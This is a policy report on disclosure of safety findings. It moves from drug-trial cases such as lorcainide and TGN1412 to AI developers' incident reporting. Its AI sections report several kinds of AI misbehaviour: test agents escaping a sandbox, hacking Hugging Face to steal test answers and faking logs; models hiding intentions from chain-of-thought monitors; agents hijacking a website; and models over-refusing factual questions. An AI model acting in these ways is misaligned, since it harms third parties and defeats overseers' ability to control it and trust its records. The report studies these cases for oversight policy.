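By 1993, large trials had shown that several other anti-arrhythmic drugs increased deaths after a heart attack. According to *The true lorcainide story* (Chalmers, 2015), Cowley and colleagues published their trial when they saw that it could have given a warning of this. Based mainly on what happened with other drugs, Hampton thinks in retrospect that lorcainide probably did cause the extra deaths, but says that nobody can know.

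Hampton also argues that the lorcainide trial would have strengthened the reviews of anti-arrhythmic drugs that appeared in the late 1980s. A rough calculation partly supports this. A 1988 review pooled 14 trials and estimated that treatment raised the odds of early death by about a third, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase. If we add the lorcainide trial and weight the results by their precision, the interval runs from a 4% to a 105% increase, which just excludes the possibility of no effect.

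But the 1988 review was about lidocaine, an older drug. *Prophylactic lidocaine for myocardial infarction*, a later review covering 37 trials and 11,948 participants, found no significant difference in deaths between patients given lidocaine and those given a placebo or nothing. Adding the lorcainide deaths would have made the 1988 result look stronger without adding evidence about lidocaine itself.

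Hampton adds that doctors could have avoided tens of thousands of early deaths by combining the results of anti-arrhythmic trials as they came in. That estimate covers all the earlier trials, so it doesn't measure the harm from one missing trial of 95 people. Chalmers points out that even without the lorcainide trial, reviews in the late 1980s already showed that these drugs were likely to be lethal, yet doctors kept prescribing them and researchers kept testing them. One more small trial might not have persuaded people who had doubted those reviews.

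### Six volunteers in London

The TGN1412 case is closer to the models, because one team may have repeated another's dangerous experiment. TGN1412 was an antibody that bound to a receptor called CD28 and so activated T cells, which help direct the immune system. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat autoimmune disease by activating mainly the T cells that restrain immune reactions.

On 13 March 2006, the research contractor Parexel gave the antibody TGN1412 to people for the first time. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), Parexel dosed eight healthy men at ten-minute intervals from 8:00, six with TGN1412 and two with a placebo. The sixth dose of TGN1412 came at 9:00. Symptoms began one to two hours after each man's dose, so almost all six had received the drug before anyone could fall ill.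 By midnight all six needed intensive care for a cytokine storm, a flood of the molecules that immune cells use to signal to each other. They survived, but one lost fingers and toes.

According to Goldacre's book *Bad Pharma* (2012), a researcher told the subsequent official inquiry that, ten years earlier, he had given one person an antibody that acted on some of the same receptors, including CD28. That person had also become unwell, and the researcher had never published the result.

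### Could one unpublished case have warned them?

An example from the Royal Statistical Society shows how much a single reaction can matter. A researcher is 99% sure that a new drug injures only one volunteer in 1,000, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it injures 80% of them. The overall risk to the first volunteer is then about 0.9%. If that volunteer has a reaction, the researcher's belief that the drug is the dangerous kind becomes

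$$\frac{0.01\times0.8}{0.01\times0.8+0.99\times0.001}\approx0.89,$$

and the risk to the next volunteer rises to 71%.

Now suppose the first reaction stays secret and another team, starting with the same beliefs, gives the drug to six people at once. The team will expect 0.05 injuries on average when it should expect 4.3.

The unpublished test used a different antibody, so its results were weaker evidence about TGN1412. But even a one-in-ten chance that the two drugs were equally dangerous would raise the risk to each volunteer in this example from 0.9% to about 8%. Few people would think that acceptable for healthy volunteers, who can't benefit medically from the drug.

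The example assumes that the second team has no other warning, but TeGenero had several. Its brochure for investigators raised the possibility of a cytokine storm, by analogy with an earlier antibody, OKT3. A reply to the ethics committee on company letterhead described the risk as low but not impossible. In monkeys, TGN1412 had raised the levels of two signalling molecules about 9-fold at one dose and 18-fold at a higher one. The investigators didn't think this very important because the monkeys had shown no signs of illness at up to 500 times the dose per kilogram that the men would receive.

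One more case, even in a single person, might have changed the company's judgment, because it would have involved CD28 itself, whereas OKT3 binds to a different receptor. But the company had already considered a cytokine storm and judged it unlikely, so it could have explained away this case too.

Better research on TGN1412 could have helped even without anyone else's data. CD28 is present on most T cells, so it was surprising that in rodents the antibody seemed to activate mainly the kind that restrains the immune response. The Royal Statistical Society suggests that the failure to investigate this properly may be the root cause of what went wrong. If Parexel had waited a few hours after the first dose before giving the second, probably only one man would have been injured.

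According to *Key data 'missing' in drug trial*, a news report on an article in *The Lancet*, Dutch experts concluded that UK regulators had not received findings that might have warned them. This doesn't show that secrecy between researchers was to blame, because a company can fail to give a regulator even results that it has published elsewhere.

Even so, the inquiry's third recommendation, quoted in the British Pharmacological Society's *Improve early access to data from catastrophic clinical trials*, was that developers, funders and regulators speed up the collection of unpublished pre-clinical findings relevant to human safety. Applied Clinical Trials also lists information about unpublished trials and adverse reactions among the main subjects of the inquiry's recommendations. These precautions were sensible, but they don't establish that the unpublished test would have stopped the London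 trial. The claim that it could have is plausible but rests on a single patient.

### What the law requires

The best-known reporting law, the US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, would not have covered either case. The lorcainide trial had finished 27 years earlier, and the law doesn't require results from phase I trials, which are usually the first tests in people.

US law requires sponsors of the later-phase trials it covers to post summary results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials are covered and extended the requirement to trials of unapproved products. A sponsor still seeking approval can postpone posting results for up to two more years. The law set fines of up to \$10,000 a day for ignoring the deadline, and federal funders can withhold grants.

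Sponsors had little reason to fear these penalties at first. Goldacre cites a 2012 audit in which sponsors had ignored the law for four trials out of five. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, then checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the clarified rule. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, late for 23%, and not at all for 36%. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, which again suggests that commercial secrecy isn't the only problem. The Food and Drug Administration had fined nobody by then, and it sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021.

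These figures cover trials due by September 2019, so they can't show how well sponsors comply today. They suggest that even a weakly enforced law can make repetition less likely. If failures were reported at the overall rate of 64%, and each reported failure stopped further attempts, the formula from the previous section would give about 1.6 attempts per worthless drug. It gave five attempts with the publication rate that Franco and colleagues found for null results in social science.

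The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, adopted in 2014, began to apply in January 2022. It also covers phase I trials, and requires a summary of results within a year of a trial's end, whatever the outcome. Each member state sets its own penalties.

### What the rules leave out

A one-year deadline is far too long for some dangers. The men who received TGN1412 fell ill within hours, and other teams could have given similar drugs to many people before a summary was due. Companies must report unexpected serious reactions to regulators much sooner, but those reports are mostly confidential.

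These registers don't cover results from animal and laboratory tests. A company that abandons a compound because it poisoned rats may therefore never have to tell anyone, even if another company is about to give volunteers something similar.

Older trials have also gone unreported. Goldacre told Parliament that about 85% of medicines prescribed in the UK were generics that had come onto the market at least a decade earlier. Even perfect reporting of new trials would therefore add little to what doctors knew about these drugs. He wanted regulators to ask every company for a list of all the trials it had ever run on its current products.

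He also proposed a simpler check, in which an ethics committee could ask the lead investigator of a new trial, before approving it, to sign a statement that they weren't withholding the results of any trial completed more than a year earlier. He argued that the profession treats deleting awkward data points from one trial as misconduct, but that a group that leaves out whole trials faces no such consequences.

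### The case for confidentiality

Companies have reasons besides embarrassment to keep results secret. Early results can show a competitor which targets a company is pursuing and what doses it has tried. A competitor that gets this information for free may wait for others to run the expensive trials, as the free-riders in the models do.

In 2013 the European Medicines Agency planned to release the data behind each drug it had assessed. John Bell, a government adviser and professor of medicine at Oxford, warned that this "would essentially eliminate the biotechnology sector in the UK", according to the Financial Times' *Drug test rules would eliminate biotechnology sector in UK* (2013). He objected to releasing data on individual patients to anyone who asked, and to one country doing so alone when many trials are international.

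That argument is much weaker against a short public warning that a drug has injured volunteers. Goldacre noted that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had found that releasing full trial reports with some patient details removed would not be a significant administrative burden. GSK, one of the largest drug companies, had promised to release its own reports.

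The British Pharmacological Society called for faster disclosure after a 2016 trial in France in which a drug injured at least five men, one of whom died. It said that EU rules at the time allowed companies to withhold data from early human trials from the public as commercially sensitive. The society argued that patient safety should come first, and asked for early release of the protocol, the full file on the drug and the batch records. It cited the aircraft industry, where companies share information about accidents and near misses and ground planes if necessary.

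According to FDAnews' *UK Commission Calls for New Phase I Clinical Trial Rules*, the TGN1412 inquiry ultimately wanted an open database but suggested a compromise. Regulators worldwide could start with a secure database that only they could see, and regularly review the reasons for keeping it closed. A regulator with access could refuse a dangerous trial without giving the sponsor another company's data. The refusal would reveal that something had gone wrong, but much less than full publication would.

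This works only if regulators combine what different companies tell them. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that regulators do this for pre-clinical studies and help companies share data on serious reactions in first trials. A database would also need results from university researchers, who may have no product to license and little contact with a regulator. The unpublished antibody test in Goldacre's account came from a researcher who disclosed it only after the London trial had gone wrong.

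### How strong is the evidence of repeated harm?

Showing that concealment injured patients requires identifying a trial that its sponsor would have cancelled or changed had it known about an earlier, unreported one. Neither the anti-arrhythmic case nor the TeGenero case does this. Doctors kept using anti-arrhythmic drugs despite much more published evidence, and TeGenero had already considered the possibility of a cytokine storm.

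There is better evidence that people change their plans when a failure becomes public. After the London trial, the UK regulator identified six first-in-human trials that raised similar concerns and hadn't yet started. All six sponsors agreed to suspend their trials or applications until they had expert advice. If TeGenero had been able to hide what happened, those trials would probably have gone ahead. But nobody knows whether any of the six drugs would have hurt anyone, so this supports the argument for disclosure but can't be used to estimate how many injuries it prevents.

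Regulators' confidential files could provide a better test. Researchers could look for drugs that caused serious reactions in early trials, then find later trials in which another sponsor tested a drug with the same biological mechanism. They could compare cases where the earlier reaction was public with cases where it wasn't, and count how often the later sponsor went ahead, what precautions it took and how many people were injured. They would need to allow for the seriousness of the first reaction, since the most serious reactions are the hardest to conceal. Records of what the later sponsor knew would matter too, because sponsors can learn of unpublished reactions privately.

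In 2007, the Royal Statistical Society called for the UK regulator to publish an annual report on the designs of first trials in humans and the serious reactions in them, with biological drugs separated from chemical ones. It also suggested sorting the harms by whether investigators had predicted them, which would help identify injuries that knowledge of an earlier result could have prevented.

A useful comparison would probably need files from many countries, because one country might not have enough trials. The UK regulator approved about 40 first trials of antibodies in TGN1412's broad class between May 2004 and its review in spring 2006. Even if 40 trials passed without a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 7% per trial.

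## What AI developers disclose and withhold about safety

A company testing a drug must tell a regulator within days if a volunteer has an unexpected serious reaction. In Europe and the United States, AI developers have had comparable duties only since 2025, and those duties cover fewer events. Most of what outsiders know about the safety of advanced models comes from what developers choose to publish. Outsiders therefore learn of a withheld safety finding only if a victim, an insider, an auditor or the developer itself later reveals it.

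A safety finding may be an incident, in which a model does harm or gets around its limits. It may be the result of an evaluation, which tests for dangerous capabilities or unintended behaviour. It may also be a failure that staff notice in a model the company uses internally, or a safety method that didn't work. These kinds overlap, since an internal test can cause an incident.

| Finding | What developers publish | What regulators receive in confidence | What other developers receive in confidence | What can stay inside |
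|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Accounts they choose to write | Incidents that meet a legal definition | Weaknesses and attack methods, by choice | Incidents below the legal threshold |
| Evaluation result | A summary with most major releases | In the EU, a fuller report before release | Dangerous capabilities, by choice | Detailed results |
| Failure in an internal model | Occasional accounts | In California, summaries of some risk assessments | Weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, by choice | Most other failures |
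| Safety method that didn't work | Occasional research papers | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Everything |

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its testing. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

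*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what was known that month. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

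Other details came out later. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff revealed that the agents had worked together through message boards without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published their own account. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

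The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Outsiders therefore know much more about what the agents did than about what the company did.

### Why California didn't require a report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the report to include only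 the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of qualifying incident: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, an actual catastrophe, loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Only deliberate evasion counts without any harm. To qualify, the model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe by doing so.

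In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in met all these conditions, partly because outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The investigators' report came out after that hearing. Its evidence of faked logs makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, although the condition about catastrophic risk would still be hard to meet.

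The order of events shows a weakness in the law, because whether OpenAI had to report the incident depended on facts that outsiders learned only from a later investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of anything likely to change what governments know about the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that hurt nobody. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should apply SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

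If OpenAI had filed a report, its rivals would not have seen it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must be anonymous and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. A rival could learn from it that some developer's agents had escaped from a sandbox, but probably not how they did it.

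### Duties in New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, so it would have the same gap. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the report must contain the same four items as in California. Illinois has also enacted a law with the same definition, SB 315.

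The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by showing in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

Under the code, developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports would give a regulator far more information than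 the four items that California requires.

The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. The Hugging Face break-in fits that category better than anything in SB 53. But the EU's rules mainly concern models that developers supply in the EU, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the code doesn't specify the exact criteria for reporting a serious incident.

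| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Do rivals learn the content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | At most an anonymous annual summary, from 2027 |
| SB 53, internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No |
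| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | Not from the report, which goes to the state |
| EU code, incidents | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and other authorities | Not from the report, which goes to regulators |
| EU code, model report | Release of a model that the code covers | Before release | The EU's AI Office | Only what the developer publishes |

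Reports that developers make under these duties do not go to their competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes incident reporting in its slides as typically one-way, from industry to the authorities. Regulators could pass on warnings, as drug regulators can. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to alert vulnerable companies, and note that the AI Act already lets European officials share confidential information with other governments under confidentiality agreements.

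### Evaluation results

Developers publish more about their evaluations than about any other item in the table of findings. Most major releases come with a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. Before release, the EU's AI Office also receives a report on the model, its risks and the measures against them.

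AI developers sometimes publish unflattering results. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and that the company had paused some internal work until its security was stronger. OpenAI later released the model with a "critical" rating for cyber risk, the highest on its scale.

The same release lacked an assessment that OpenAI had said it would make. SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow those frameworks. In its framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI published no tiers for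 its next three major releases, including Astra.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It also said that its Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks, and that it had published evaluations under that framework. However, the Midas Project, a watchdog, said the framework includes no assessment of loss of control. Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project had made an earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI also disputed.

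Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of Astra and withheld the result, or never assessed it. Dye's buyer likewise can't distinguish a seller hiding a bad report from one who has no report. But OpenAI had publicly promised the assessment, so outsiders could see that it was missing, and the watchdog could ask about it.

Other developers have published late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a similar document, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one in August. Late publication matters more to people already using the model than to a rival deciding what to build next.

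### Failures inside the company

Staff often use a model before the public does, sometimes with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on long tasks. During limited use, staff saw failures that the usual pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. Other developers can learn from this account, but it was also comfortable to publish because OpenAI could present the problem together with its response.

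The Hugging Face break-in was less comfortable to disclose. OpenAI took responsibility for it the day after publishing that post, although Arnold and Llerena think the law may not have required it to say anything. The agents, built partly on an unreleased model, had got past the company's containment. KQED quotes OpenAI as saying that it needed to strengthen its model's alignment, its cyber protections during evaluations and its monitoring of internal tests.

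Arnold and Llerena list several important questions that OpenAI's account left open, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

The disclosure shows that a developer will sometimes publish a finding against its apparent interest, but not how often. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI may also have expected to be identified as its source eventually.

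The law barely covers internal failures that don't count as critical safety incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page where developers file them. A developer that makes no such assessment has nothing to summarise, although its own framework may commit it to making one. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do a risk assessment badly or not at all if a reporting duty depends on it and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

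### Safety methods that didn't work

No reporting law described here requires developers to disclose that a safety method has failed. Those who do usually disclose it in a research paper, where the failure may appear as the limit of a partial success. For example, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that covert actions fell about 30-fold but some serious failures remained. The models also often realised they were being tested, so the researchers couldn't be sure how much of the improvement was real.

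Google DeepMind disclosed a clearer dead end. Its researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the method did worse than a much simpler one at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and said they would give this line of research lower priority. Competitors could read the result and reconsider their own plans, which the firms in Akcigit and Liu's model try to prevent.

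Nobody outside the companies can say how typical this paper is. Franco and colleagues could count unpublished null results in social science because a single programme had a list of every experiment it had run. AI developers publish no such list of the safety methods they have tried, so the published failures could be most of the total or a small part of it.

### What developers tell one another

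The main private channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Meserole (2026), told the US Congress that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members. In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that members may share: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including a model's ability to act autonomously. An escape from a sandbox could count as a weakness or a capability. A safety method that didn't work doesn't clearly fit any category, unless its failure exposes a weakness.

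According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared safety information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and have used it to make their models safer. The Forum planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership. The update gives no figures on how often members share, and the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't check what members hold back. The members' agreement allows sharing but doesn't require it. In May 2026, the Forum called for clearer rules and protections to encourage sharing.

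In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), says that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse than Anthropic would have liked. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

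When two companies test each other's models, neither can keep a failure quiet by not reporting it, because its rival has run the tests. A rival may have reason to exaggerate, but here each company was exposed to the other's findings. But the tests covered only released models, so neither company learned about the other's internal failures or abandoned methods.

The newest channel for sharing safety information is so far mostly a plan. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and say they are committed to sharing information and early warnings.

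The details are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including between AI companies, and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. They set no deadline and don't say which incidents would lead to an alert. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the Call lacked teeth. The text goes further on evaluations, where the signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository.

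### Reasons to stay silent

AI developers have reason to hide failures from regulators, courts and customers as well as from rivals. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. In November he sued the company, saying its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

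The suit concerns the hack, not the decision to disclose it, and Hugging Face had already made the attack public. But a developer whose models had broken into a company less likely to notice might decide it was safer to say nothing. The European Commission has tried to reduce this fear by saying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the firm adds that this principle is still untested.

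Mandatory reporting would also reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to disclose. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August 2026, though it had once opposed the bill. A stronger law would put the same burden on OpenAI's competitors.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. They may have reviewed their records after OpenAI's announcement, or found it easier to admit to an incident once a competitor had. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either.

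### How withheld findings come out

Insiders sometimes reveal what a company has kept quiet. In 2024 the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

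SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks or violations of the law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), it covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. The digest mentions no protection for telling the press or a competitor. These employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, so a warning could reach the state without reaching other developers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

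Auditors can find things that no employee reports, but they depend on the access a company gives them. METR and Redwood Research saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. The California lawsuit may reveal more, since a court can order a company to hand over documents it wouldn't show an auditor voluntarily.

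Journalists also uncover incidents. Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed episode in May 2026 in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. A rough way to estimate how much stays hidden is to take the incidents that someone else revealed and count how many the developer had already disclosed. For the Hugging Face and German incidents, the count is zero out of two.

Two cases are weak evidence of how often developers disclose incidents. A developer that disclosed 78% of its incidents would still have a 5% chance of having disclosed neither. The sample is also skewed because journalists look for incidents that companies haven't disclosed. And OpenAI apparently didn't yet know that its models were behind the attack when Hugging Face announced it, so it may have had no chance to disclose it first. A fairer method would be to start with a list of break-ins compiled by the organisations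 that suffered them, including any never made public, and check which ones the developers had reported.

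## Whether withheld safety findings lead AI developers to repeat risky trials

The argument that one developer's hidden incident causes another developer's accident needs four premises: developers face the same hazards, some of them withhold what they find, their rivals then try the same thing, and those rivals would have stopped or changed course if they had known. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the first two premises fairly well. There is much less evidence that rivals repeat a trial because another developer withheld its findings, or that a warning would have stopped them.

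### The same mistake at two companies

Before answering, many AI models write out their reasoning in text called a chain of thought. Developers monitor this text to catch a model that is planning to misbehave. In March 2025, OpenAI warned that this safeguard is fragile, because a model penalised in training for what it writes there can learn to hide its intentions and misbehave anyway. So developers try to keep the text away from the software that scores a model's work during training.

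Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally exposed models' chains of thought to scoring code during training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had caused this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models. OpenAI found the same kind of mistake when it built a system to detect it and scanned past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the mistake affected 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

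Anthropic's report came too late to prevent that, since the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, a month earlier. Anthropic had also described two previous cases, one of them tiny, in documents about older models. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI's engineers had read about them, but OpenAI had published its own warning, so they didn't need Anthropic's to know about the hazard.

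It isn't a clear case of concealment either. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that the larger error went unnoticed for a long time, so Anthropic could not have been withholding it during that period. Two developers made the same mistake, but there is no sign that either made it because the other kept quiet.

The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 are also evidence that AI developers face some of the same hazards. But nobody has shown that earlier disclosure by one of these companies would have prevented an incident at another.

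### What developers keep to themselves

Developers withhold some findings, as the undisclosed incidents in the previous section show. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that lessons from AI failures are "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all". Promises to share can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks for its commitment to inform governments and other companies, because the commitment uses phrases like "may" and "aim to".

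Some of this silence may have a legal cause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that developers may avoid working together on safety because they fear antitrust action, even if the fear is unfounded. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to clarify what the law allows. By September 2026 antitrust law seemed less of an obstacle, at least to OpenAI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026) that OpenAI's head of global policy said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for weeks and didn't need an antitrust exemption to do so.

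### Would a warning have changed anything?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to a visible response. That is discouraging, but those reports cover AI incidents in general, and an engineer might take more notice of a failure in a method she was about to use.

The chain-of-thought errors are mixed evidence. Anthropic had noticed the tiny error in Claude Opus 4.6, but the larger one also affected that model and continued into Mythos Preview. If a company can miss an error so similar to one it already knows about, a rival might miss it too.

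But a precise warning might have taken little effort to act on. Redwood Research suggests that someone at Anthropic could have inspected 100 random samples of what the scoring code received. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of finding at least one bad sample is over 99.9%. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the chance is 78%. For the tiny error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, it is at most 1%. A rival that knew what to look for would have had a good chance of finding the larger errors within hours, but would probably have missed the tiny one.

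Developers may also continue risky research even when they fully understand the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm, and both firms know how large it is.

If its rival has stopped, a firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage growth in its profits would exceed the risk of disaster over the same period. For example, it would continue if another year of research would raise its future profits by 10% and carried a 4% risk of disaster. Once the risk exceeds the growth, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by that point. But if they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which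 neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

These firms need to know whether their rival has stopped. Sharing safety findings wouldn't help them, because they have nothing to learn from each other about the danger. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too.

### Five trials instead of one

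Suppose that a new way of training or deploying a model is unsafe, and has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident each time a developer tries it. If the first developer finds that the method doesn't work and says so, and everyone else drops it, the total risk is 5%. If the first developer says nothing and four others independently try the method, the chance of at least one serious incident is

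$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23.$$

Disclosure reduces the risk less if rivals sometimes ignore it. If each of the other four had a 50% chance of going ahead anyway, the risk would be 14%. If all five started at the same time, disclosure would come too late to help.

The 23% also assumes that the trials are independent. At the other extreme, there might be a 5% chance that the method causes an incident at every developer that tries it, and a 95% chance that it is harmless. The chance of at least one incident would then be 5% however many developers tried it. Concealment could still lead to five incidents instead of one, unless the first was so public that the other developers heard about it anyway.

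This kind of external harm can reverse the conclusions of the earlier models. The next table uses the running example, in which each trial costs 1, and adds a 5% chance of an incident to every trial of a bad method. The incidents are discovered only after the trials have ended, so they don't affect when the parties stop.

| Arrangement for two parties | Trials of a bad method | Chance of an incident | Chance of abandoning a good method |
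|---|---|---|---|
| Planner who counts incidents, at a cost of 20 each | 4 | 19% | 41% |
| Public results | 5 | 23% | 33% |
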